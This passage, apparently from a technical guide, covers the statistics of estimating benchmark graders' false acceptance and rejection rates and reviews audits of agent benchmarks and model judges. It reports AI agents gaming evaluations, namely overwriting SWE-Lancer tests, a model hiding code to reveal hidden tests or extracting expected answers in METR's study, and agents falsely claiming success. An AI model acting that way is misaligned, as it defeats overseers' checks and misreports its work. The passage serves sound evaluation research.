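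The direction of the error depends on whether the experts label a larger share of the accepted attempts or of the rejected ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the usual medical case, in which only people with positive results have the definitive examination. The test then seems to miss a smaller share of sick people, and wrongly flag a larger share of healthy people, than it really does. For a grader, labelling a larger share of the accepted attempts would make the false rejection rate look too low and the false acceptance rate too high. Pooling in the example above had the opposite effect because the experts labelled a quarter of the rejected attempts but only a sixth of the accepted ones.

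Verification bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 and found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. Anyone publishing a grader check can help readers by including the four labelled counts, $A$ and $R$, since readers need them to recompute the rates.

### When the weights are not enough

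Weighting works only if the attempts to label were chosen at random within each group. De Groot and colleagues point out that if information other than the group also influenced the choice, even the shares within each group are biased, and that it's impossible to tell from the data whether unrecorded reasons played a part.

When labels are missing for agent attempts, the most likely reason is length. Suppose the experts label 90 of 100 accepted attempts, find 15 bad, and skip the other ten because they run to hundreds of steps. Dropping the ten assumes that long attempts are as good as short ones. Without that assumption, the number of bad attempts could be anywhere from 15 to 25, and the false acceptance rate from 19.7% to 29.0%. It is usually worth having someone read the ten trajectories.

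A related mistake is to check accepted and rejected attempts by different standards. De Groot and colleagues give the example of a study of the elbow extension test, which doctors use to rule out fractures. Patients who failed the test had an X-ray, while most of those who passed had a telephone call a week or so later. The published results treated the two checks as equivalent. When de Groot and colleagues used the 181 patients who had passed the test but had an X-ray anyway, the share of passing patients without a fracture fell below the desired 97%. A grader study would make the same mistake if experts reviewed accepted attempts carefully but only glanced at rejected ones, because they would probably miss some of the good work among the rejected attempts.

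### How uncertain the rates are

Fifteen bad attempts in 100 could easily have been 10 or 20 with a different draw. The Wilson interval gives a range for the underlying share. For an observed share $\hat p$ in $n$ labels, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. For 15 in 100 this gives 9.3% to 23.3%, and for 8 in 100 it gives 4.1% to 15.0%. The more familiar interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, shrinks to nothing when the experts find no errors, which is absurd. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods in simulations of small AI evaluations and recommends Wilson for a single share with 15 to 100 items.

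These are intervals for $w$ and $m$, and each error rate depends on both. With $m$ fixed at 8%, varying $w$ across its interval moves the false acceptance rate $a$ from 13.2% to 27.5%. With $w$ fixed at 15%, varying $m$ across its interval moves $a$ only from 19.0% to 20.9%. So nearly all the uncertainty about false acceptance comes from the accepted sample and, by the same reasoning, nearly all of it about false rejection comes from the rejected sample.

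To take both samples into account at once, it is easiest to work with the odds $a/(1-a)$, here 90 to 368. If $n_A$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of labels in the two groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-w}{n_A\,w} + \frac{m}{n_R\,(1-m)}}$$

or 0.24. Multiplying and dividing the odds by $e^{1.96 \times 0.24}$ and converting back gives a false acceptance rate between 13.3% and 28.1%. Swapping the roles of the two groups gives a false rejection rate between 3.1% and 10.9%. (If the conclusion is only about these 1,000 attempts, the intervals are somewhat too wide, since the experts have already seen a fair part of them.)

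With 200 expert labels, the false acceptance rate is still uncertain by a factor of two and the false rejection rate by a factor of more than three. Moving 50 labels from the rejected to the accepted group would narrow the interval for false acceptance to 14.2–26.5% and widen the one for false rejection to 2.4–13.9%. This makes sense if wrongly accepted work is the main worry.

A single label in a thinly sampled group can change the estimate a lot. In Cronin and Vickers' illustration, each of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan stands for ten people. If those biopsies had found two cancers, the scan's estimated detection rate would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%. METR's estimate is as fragile because it rests on one issue in 27. The Wilson interval for that proportion runs from 0.7% to 18.3%, so on the rough conversion above, the false rejection rate could be from about 1% to 28%.

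### When the experts find no errors

If the true error share is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent labels is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, known as the rule of three. A hundred labels without an error are therefore compatible with an error share of up to about 3%, and lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 labels without an error.

The bound applies only to the group the experts sampled. Suppose a grader accepts 950 of a strong agent's attempts and rejects 50, all of them bad. Experts label 100 of the accepted attempts and find none bad. The share of bad attempts among those accepted is then below about 3%, but 3% of 950 is still 28 or 29 bad attempts, so the grader could be accepting 36% of all the bad work. This sample is therefore good evidence that most of the agent's accepted work is correct, but much weaker evidence that the grader catches bad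 work.

Weighting doesn't help here, since zero times any weight is zero. Cronin and Vickers discuss a published study of 435 women in which a self-taken swab had a detection rate of 100% for cervical cancer, even after correction for verification bias. Only 122 of the women had received the definitive examination. One missed case among them would have lowered the figure to 70%.

### Several attempts at one task

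The intervals so far assume that the labels are independent, which is often false for agent benchmarks. If an agent tries the seaborn task described earlier five times and makes the same mistake each time, the experts will find five wrong acceptances, all due to the same gap in the developers' test. Labels for different tasks from the same repository can be related too, because the same developers wrote the tests.

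The usual measure of this is the intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it for agent benchmarks as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks, as opposed to differences between attempts at the same task. If it is $\rho$ and every task has $k$ labelled attempts, then $n$ labels are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho}$$

independent ones. When $\rho$ is 1, all attempts at a task turn out the same way, and 100 labels on 20 tasks are worth 20.

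Even a modest correlation between attempts from the same repository makes the estimated error rate less precise. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of coding agents, found correlations of 0.155, 0.082 and 0.153 within repositories for three measures of the agents' behaviour. None of these measures is a grader's error rate, but they give an idea of how large the correlation might be. With a correlation of 0.15 and ten labelled attempts from each of ten repositories, the 100 labels give about as much information as 43 independent ones, and the interval around an estimated error rate of 15% widens from 9.3–23.3% to 7.2–28.6%.

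The effect differs so much between datasets that it has to be calculated each time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured it on question-and-answer tests. On one with several questions about each reading passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, and on another it was only 1.1 times. A third test has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its ratio of 1.88 means that 2,500 questions were worth about 700. For a simple share such as $w$, the calculation is

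$$\text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, $\bar s$ is the average, and $c$ runs over the tasks or repositories. Deviations add up within a group before squaring, so errors that occur together count for more.

For the two weighted rates, resampling whole tasks is simpler:

1. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
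2. For each task drawn, take every attempt at it, labelled or not.
3. Recount $A$, $R$, $w$ and $m$, and recalculate both error rates.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, used this kind of resampling for pass rates on 15 tasks with five attempts each. One model passed 60 of its 75 attempts. Resampling tasks gave an interval of 62.7% to 93.3%, whereas a Wilson interval that treated the attempts as independent would be 69.6% to 87.5%.

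Resampling needs a reasonable number of groups. García-Carrasco and colleagues call their intervals approximate because they have only 15 tasks, and Arawjo advises against resampling methods in general for fewer than 100 items. METR resampled individual patches, but its five models had worked on the same 95 issues, so its intervals are probably too narrow. It could have resampled issues instead. Resampling its three repositories would have been pointless, because there are only ten different ways to draw three from three with replacement. With so few repositories, it is better to show each one's result separately, which METR also did.

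Spreading the labels across more tasks is a better remedy. With a within-task correlation of 0.5, five labels on each of 20 tasks provide about as much information as 33 independent labels, while one label on each of 100 tasks provides as much as 100. Each label then needs a weight proportional to the number of attempts it represents. If the experts label one accepted attempt per task, a label from a task with five accepted attempts gets five times the weight of a label from a task with one.

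### Using the agent's own confidence to choose

Experts can also draw their sample according to how confident the model was in its own work. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, ask a model to state the probability that each answer is correct, sort the answers into groups by that number, and label a random sample from each group. The estimated true rate is

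$$\hat\theta = \sum_j \pi_j\,\hat\theta_j$$

where $\pi_j$ is the share of all answers that fall into group $j$ and $\hat\theta_j$ is the share of labelled answers in that group that are correct. It is the same weighting as before, with groups based on confidence instead of the grader's verdict.

The stated confidence doesn't need to be calibrated, because it is used only to sort answers into groups. The experts' labels supply each group's accuracy. If a model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%, the estimate will still be right on average. Grouping answers by confidence improves precision only if the groups differ in accuracy.

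How the labels are divided among confidence groups can greatly affect the precision of the estimate. Choi and colleagues tested this on 8,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, hiding the answers and revealing a few at a time to imitate expert labelling. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.54% correctly. With 200 labels, the typical error in estimating this figure was 4.56 percentage points when every confidence group received the same number of labels, and 2.46 points when each received labels in proportion to its size. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Dividing the 200 labels equally was therefore only about as precise as labelling 75 questions at random.

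This is because most answers fell into one or two confidence groups, which therefore determine the overall accuracy. Equal division gives those groups too few labels and gives many to groups that barely affect the result. The invented grader's split of 600 to 400 is less uneven, so equal division adds little error. Labelling 100 of each gives an error of 2.4 points on the true rate, compared with 2.3 for labelling 120 and 80.

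In theory, giving more labels to groups whose accuracy is close to 50% can reduce the error, since their results vary most. The ideal number of labels for a group is proportional to $\pi_j\sqrt{\theta_j(1-\theta_j)}$, but calculating it requires knowing the accuracies beforehand. Choi and colleagues therefore also describe a two-stage version, which uses ten labels per group to estimate the accuracies roughly and then allocates the remaining labels based on those estimates. Simply pooling the two stages can bias the result, because the early labels influenced how many later ones each group received. Their estimate instead counts the early answers as they are and uses only the later labels to estimate the rest of the group. The two-stage version would help little on these data, because even the ideal division had an error of 2.41 points, against 2.46 for the proportional one.

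The test used single answers with a perfect answer key, so it doesn't show how informative an agent's confidence is after an hour of editing files, or what happens when the experts err. The method also estimates only the true rate, not the grader's errors. To estimate both, the experts can sort attempts by both verdict and confidence, for example into four groups, and weight each group's results by its size. The group of confident attempts that the grader rejected may be very small, and having only a few labels there would cause the same problem as having few biopsies after normal scans.

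## What audits of tests and rules have found

Published audits of programmatic graders rarely give enough information to calculate both how often a grader accepts bad work and how often it rejects good work, because most examined only one kind of verdict or picked tasks that already looked suspicious. They are more useful for understanding why a grader goes wrong, and the reason usually determines which of the two errors it makes.

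### How tests and rules go wrong

A test suite accepts bad work when no test exercises the defect. The seaborn patch passed because no test had missing values in only one column. KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast code for graphics processors, compares the agent's code with a reference program on random inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that only the numbers in those inputs varied, never their shape or their layout in memory, so code that would fail on another shape could pass. They estimate that this inflated the share of programs graded correct by about 31 percentage points.

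A rule can also accept bad work because it checks for a sign of success rather than success itself. In CVE-Bench, agents attack websites with known security holes. In one kind of attack, the agent uses the SLEEP command to make the site's database pause, then infers information from the delay. The grader searched the database log for that command, so an agent could pass by including it in a query without causing a pause. Correcting this lowered the measured success rate by about 33 points.

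Tests reject good work when they require something that the task never mentioned. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue asks for type hints to appear in diagrams. The developers' fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, so a correct fix without a function with that name fails before any test has run. In another task, from the algebra library SymPy, the developers' change fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees a description of only one.

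Comparing the final state with a stored copy can also wrongly reject attempts. BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, compares a simulator's state with the expected state. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found that BFCL rejected some attempts over punctuation or over fields unrelated to the request. Such checks can also stop working over time. OSWorld's browser tasks rely on the layout of real websites, and by 2025 changes to those sites had broken 13 of 46 tasks. Zhu and colleagues calculate that this lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points.

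A wrong reference answer can make a grader reject correct answers and accept answers that repeat the mistake. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a customer who cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answers $708, and the database and all five expected actions are right. The grader still fails the attempt because it looks for "1628" in the reply, a total that includes the cancelled flights.

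Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, looked for such contradictions by having language models compare each task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, they found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors then confirmed. One task asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the script searches the list for drug names. An agent that follows the instructions fails. Nine subject experts had helped to validate this benchmark, and still missed the defects. (Twelve is a count of confirmed discoveries, so it doesn't show how many defects remain.)

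Experts had independently revised 17 of 50 bioinformatics tasks. Five models checked the 50 tasks for less than $15 and together found 20 of the 24 separate problems behind those revisions. At that price, it makes sense to run such a check before paying experts to read trajectories. Experts still need to judge the models' other findings, since nobody knows how many of them are real problems.

Some graders give credit for doing nothing. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. On the retail tasks, empty responses would have scored only 6%, because fewer of those tasks have an unchanged database as the correct result. These figures describe the benchmark as it was in 2025. Its successor, τ²-bench, can also check the agent's actions and what it tells the customer, but Vaghasiya and colleagues still found a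 task in which a customer asks to return two orders and the agent passes by transferring the customer to a human without returning anything.

Finally, an agent may be able to change the test. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the machine where the agent worked. Zhu and colleagues point out that the agent could list and overwrite the archive's contents without the password. It could then replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any work.

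These cases come from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues applied to ten popular benchmarks. They found seven with faulty task designs, seven with faulty grading, and none that met all their criteria for reporting. The faults are therefore common, but the counts don't measure how many verdicts they affect.

### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

METR's March 2026 study, the source of the small sample of rejected patches discussed earlier, compares a test suite's results with the judgments of maintainers, who decide what enters a project. It used SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks left after OpenAI had engineers screen the original benchmark for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. Four active maintainers took part: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. Their projects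 account for 95 of the 500 tasks.

METR gave the maintainers 296 patches from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that human developers had written for the same issues and that the projects had merged. They reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would a normal contribution, and either accepted each one or asked for changes and gave a reason. In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests.

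The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, or about 32 of 47. The projects had already merged all of these patches, so a maintainer's refusal is weaker evidence of a bad patch than it seems. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

The maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 34.9 percentage points below the tests' before the adjustment (standard error 2.2) and 24.2 points below after it (standard error 2.7). These gaps imply that the tests accepted about 58% of the attempts and the maintainers about 23%, so the maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the patches that had passed.

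Only some of the other 61% were refused because of bugs. METR sorted the refusals into patches that don't fix the issue, patches that break other code, patches of poor quality, and a few without a recorded reason. Poor quality includes verbose code and code that ignores the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to detect. The mix of reasons also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't fix the issue. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches moved from failing the tests to being refused only for quality. The share of passing patches counted as wrong therefore depends on whether "good" means that the bug is gone or that the patch is ready to merge. METR's headline figures use the second meaning.

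METR also tried an easier standard, which counts a patch as good if the maintainer considers it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches meet this standard. The unadjusted gap falls from 34.9 to 23.8 points, which suggests that small objections account for a fair part of it, but not all.

The gap appears in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer, so pytest's large gap could be due to a strict reviewer just as easily as to its code.

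METR is less sure about the trend. The adjusted maintainer score rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the data are also compatible with no difference. Limiting the comparison to models that were the best available when they came out reduces the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the maintainer score rose faster than the test score. The study is good evidence that test scores overstated how much work was mergeable, but only weak evidence that the gap is growing.

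### What dividing by 68% assumes

Let $g$ be the share of test-passing agent patches that are good enough to merge. Suppose a maintainer accepts a good agent patch with probability $s$ and a bad one with probability $b$. The share they accept is then

$$g\,s + (1-g)\,b$$

METR's adjustment sets $s$ to 68%, the rate for human patches, and $b$ to zero. The table shows how much the answer depends on these two values if maintainers accept 39% of the patches that passed.

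| Good agent patches accepted ($s$) | Bad agent patches accepted ($b$) | Implied share of passing patches that are good ($g$) |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0% | 57% |
| 68% | 10% | 50% |
| 68% | 20% | 40% |
| 55% | 0% | 71% |
| 80% | 0% | 49% |

The assumption that $b$ is zero looks doubtful. Reviewers who reject a third of the patches their projects once merged probably also approve some that the projects would have rejected. If so, the adjustment makes agents look better than they are.

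$s$ could be too high or too low. METR notes that maintainers may have recognised human patches from their project's history. If so, 68% is too high for agents, whose good patches had no such advantage, and the adjustment is too small. But maintainers might refuse a good agent patch less often than a human one if agents tend to write shorter or more conventional fixes. Nobody measured this. A direct check would be to have several maintainers review the same agent patches and count how often one accepts what the others refuse.

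The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. The Wilson interval for 32 of 47 runs from 54% to 80%, and over that range the adjusted gap varies from about 16 to 29 points. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty.

The maintainers were only partly blinded. METR didn't tell them who had written a patch, though it concedes that they might have guessed from the style. It did tell them that the patches had passed an automated grader, because they couldn't run the project's usual checks on old versions of the code. Maintainers who relied on that verdict, which was the one being audited, would have looked less carefully for bugs, so the true gap could be larger than the measured one. METR also checked whether maintainers became harsher or more lenient after seeing several patches for the same issue, and found no sign of either.

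METR took the 31 failing patches from a pilot and a later check, so they aren't a random sample. The tests had rejected valid work on one of 27 issues. Correcting for that barely changes METR's results, but a non-random sample is weak evidence of how often tests reject valid work.

The agents also had only one try. Human contributors usually revise a patch after a reviewer's comments, and the 47 human patches had already been through that process. An agent could perhaps quickly fix code that ignores the project's conventions if it were told about the problem. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't produce mergeable patches, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the quality problems. It also doesn't claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. It concludes that someone who reads a score of 60% as the share of real issues an agent would resolve is likely to overestimate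 how useful the agent is without human feedback. This conclusion is limited to part of one benchmark, one program for running the models, and models no newer than September 2025.

### Tool calls and computer use

Vaghasiya and colleagues checked the graders of four benchmarks in which agents call external tools. Three experts read the trajectories of 496 attempts and disagreed with 92 of the graders' verdicts (18.5%).

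| Benchmark | Grader | Attempts reviewed | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Database comparison and checks on messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of calls and simulator state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

The overall 18.5% depends on how many attempts the experts reviewed from each benchmark, so it isn't a rate for tool-calling benchmarks in general. For the two benchmarks with programmatic graders, the rate is 51 of 312, or 16.3%.

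The rate at which a grader and experts disagree doesn't show whether the grader's scores are too high or too low. Vaghasiya and colleagues report the direction of the disagreements only for τ²-bench, where the grader wrongly rejected eight attempts and wrongly accepted three. Using the experts' labels would therefore raise the agent's success rate by 4.5 percentage points. The audit doesn't give the number of attempts the grader accepted, which is needed to calculate its false acceptance and false rejection rates.

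The results also call for caution because each benchmark was tested with only one agent. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't say how they chose the attempts, or whether the experts knew the grader's verdict before giving their own. The experts spent 89 hours in total, which is less than eleven minutes per attempt. If all three read every attempt, each expert averaged less than four minutes on it. The records may also contain errors, because the example about cancelled flights appears under the retail tasks.

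The same paper proposes a replacement, Tool-Veritas, which first checks the final state and uses a model judge only for what such checks can't cover. For this grader, the paper reports enough data to calculate both error rates. Experts accepted 365 of 420 attempts by six models, and the grader rejected 19 of those 365, a false rejection rate of 5.2%. It accepted none of the 55 attempts that the experts rejected. By the rule of three, zero in 55 is compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to about 5%, and the true bound is looser because all six models worked on the same 70 tasks. The check would be more convincing if someone other than the grader's developers had done it.

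*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* audited only attempts recorded as failures. Of 150 such attempts, 16 (10.7%) were good work that the grader had rejected, and 7 (4.7%) were on broken tasks. Another 5 were unclear.

| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Good work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
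| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The faults differ with the kind of check. WebArena compares answers with stored text, and it marked as wrong an agent's correct list of the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts of a book forum. OSWorld inspects the final state of a computer and missed valid alternative solutions. One of its tasks requires the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where some encountered search engines that no longer worked or that required proof that the user was human.

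WorkArena looks the best, with none of its 24 audited rejections found wrong, but the true error rate could still be about one in eight. The auditors sampled cases at random within each benchmark and agent, but they chose how many to take from each benchmark, so a different mix would change the pooled percentages.

The audit covered only recorded failures, so it can't show how often these graders accept bad work. The 10.7% is the share of those failures that were really good work, while the false rejection rate is the share of all good work that the graders rejected. Suppose an agent passes 10 of 100 attempts, all deservedly, and 10.7% of its 90 failures are really good work. The grader has then rejected nearly half of the agent's good work. If the agent had passed 80 of 100, all deservedly, the same 10.7% would mean that the grader had rejected less than 3% of its good work.

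### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

In February 2026, OpenAI reported flaws in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it had audited. It chose these from the benchmark's 500 problems because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the pylint example. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention, as in the SymPy example. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

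The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and that is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. OpenAI selected problems that a model kept failing, so the audit was more likely to find tests that reject good work. Tests that accept bad work make problems easier to pass, so most of them are probably among the problems that OpenAI left out.

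Some models pass the unfair tests because their training data included the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description never clearly specifies. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. Unfair tests can therefore favour an agent trained on the project's history, and agents' ranks may change for reasons unrelated to their skill.

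OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter examined each task's instructions, tests and recorded attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two reviews. The first, in which AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. The second, in which five engineers judged each task, found 249, or 34.1%.

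These percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, but they are calculated as if all 445 unflagged tasks were sound, so any faults the filter missed would raise them. They could also be too high, because the engineers saw only flagged tasks. The engineers formed a view before reading the filter's analysis, which helps, but reviewers who know that every task is under suspicion may find fault more readily. "Not broken" was not the most common label for any of the 286 flagged tasks. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have tested both concerns.

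"Broken" also covers faults with opposite effects. Overly strict tests and missing requirements make agents fail, whereas tests with low coverage let incomplete fixes pass. The two reviews disagree most about low coverage. The engineers named it as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents that reviewed the benchmark did so in only 4.1%.

The best models had reached 80.3% on these 731 tasks, or about 587 passes. The engineers judged 249 of the tasks broken, which leaves 482, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Models can evidently pass many broken tasks, whether by guessing the missing requirement, from memory, or because the tests are too lenient. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract 30 points from a score or to treat 70% as the highest possible.

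An earlier audit of SWE-bench Pro by Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark, found wrong verdicts in roughly a third of the trials it reviewed, according to VentureBeat. Datacurve used a language model to check the verdicts, so its figure can't replace one based on expert labels.

### How one grading rule moves a headline figure

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the agent succeeds at half the time. Changing the grader changes this figure far more than it changes a success rate. In the maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. METR is confident that the difference is large but not in the exact values, because SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length to estimate them precisely.

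In June 2026, a decision about cheating had an even larger effect. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

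| Detected cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure or a success assumes that an honest attempt would have had the same result. Leaving cheating attempts out assumes that they resemble the other attempts at tasks of the same length. It also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. All three figures count any cheating that METR didn't notice as success.

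Counting stolen answers as failures is the natural rule for a claim about how often the model delivers acceptable work under these conditions, since an expert would be unlikely to accept one. But the resulting figure may underestimate what the model can do. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

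## Testing a model judge before relying on it

A model judge's errors are much harder to find by reading its prompt than a test suite's are by reading its tests, so the judge's verdicts have to be compared with labels for the same attempts. The result applies only to the tested combination of model, instructions and input.

### What the judge receives

The simplest model judge reads only the user's request and the agent's final reply, so it can miss serious faults. Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026) shows this with a simulated customer-support desk. In one case, the agent refunds the correct amount but skips the required eligibility check. Its reply is identical to that of an agent that did everything properly, so the judge can't tell the two apart.

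When Mohammadi gave the same model the full trajectory and told it to check each step, it caught every fault that left the reply unchanged but missed 82% of the faults that put an invented promise to the customer in the reply. A judge that was given every step but asked only about the reply separated faulty from clean runs by 69 points instead of 100 on the faults that left the reply unchanged.

A full trajectory also contains the agent's account of its work, which may be wrong. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this claim.

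In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested whether five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could tell agents' false claims of success from real successes on τ²-bench. Agents had claimed success in 616 of 1,730 failed attempts. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false claim more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success, so guessing gives 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, even when given the benchmark's own task specification. Attempts with confident wording scored 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

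This was a hard test because it left out failures that the agent admitted. It doesn't show that the closing message alone caused the errors, because the judges still scored no higher than 0.65 with a prompt that removed that message.

A randomised experiment on code found no such effect. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, showed three newer judges the same patches with no message, with the agent's own closing message, and with a message the agent had written about a different issue. On failed patches, adding the agent's own message changed the acceptance rate by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points, all compatible with zero. The results probably differ because these judges could see the complete patch, whereas a judge of a customer-service conversation has to work out from the tool calls whether anything changed. Running a judge with and without the closing message is a simple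 way to test whether the message sways it.

Sometimes the judge doesn't receive what its designers think it does. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a report by the data company Scale AI, describes a judge that gave only half marks to a financial memo known to be perfect. The software that prepared the judge's input had dropped the charts. The judge marked the chart items as correct while noting that it couldn't verify them. Once a vision model processed the charts, the perfect memo scored 0.98, and the judge failed another memo in which a chart bar showed a loss as a gain.

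A rubric can also include a requirement that the reference standard ignores. τ-bench's written policy forbids an agent from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, but the benchmark's reward checks only the final database. Li asked the judges whether the agent had followed the policy. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, rejected 350 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successful conversations and cited this rule in 31.7% of its explanations. As with DMAIC-Bench's scorer, such rejections count as errors even if the judge followed its instructions correctly, so the experts and the judge need to apply the same rule.

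### Splitting the labels

Labels that developers have used to refine a judge, as the developers of *CXBench* did, can't also provide a fair measure of the finished judge. Arawjo notes that judge systems rarely keep the two uses apart, although machine-learning researchers routinely do so for other models. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the labelled attempts at random into a tuning set and a check set, keeping all attempts at the same task together. Otherwise the prompt may be fitted to tasks that appear in the check.
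2. Write and revise the prompt using only the tuning set. Any examples quoted in the prompt must come from there too.
3. Freeze the judge, including the model version, the prompt, the input, the sampling settings and the rule for unreadable verdicts.
4. Run it once on the check set and count the right and wrong acceptances and rejections for each type of task.
5. Report both error rates with their intervals, weighting the labels if the check set over-represents accepted or rejected attempts.

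If the result prompts another revision, the check set has become part of the tuning set, and the revised judge needs fresh labels.

A judge can be only partly frozen when another company hosts the model. Li sent the same patches to the same three judges again much later and got the same verdict in 88.5% to 92.4% of cases. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts before the study was complete. Storing every verdict and including some repeated runs in the check is therefore worthwhile.

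The check set needs enough bad attempts to estimate the false acceptance rate precisely. If 20 of its 100 attempts are bad and the judge accepts 4 of those 20, the false acceptance rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of 8% to 42%. Breaking the results down by task type leaves even fewer bad attempts in each group. A judge that accepts none of ten bad attempts of one type could still have a false acceptance rate of 26% on that type. The breakdown is still useful because it can reveal weaknesses that the overall rate hides. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge missed 14% of all faults but 82% of the invented promises.

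### How reused labels flatter the judge

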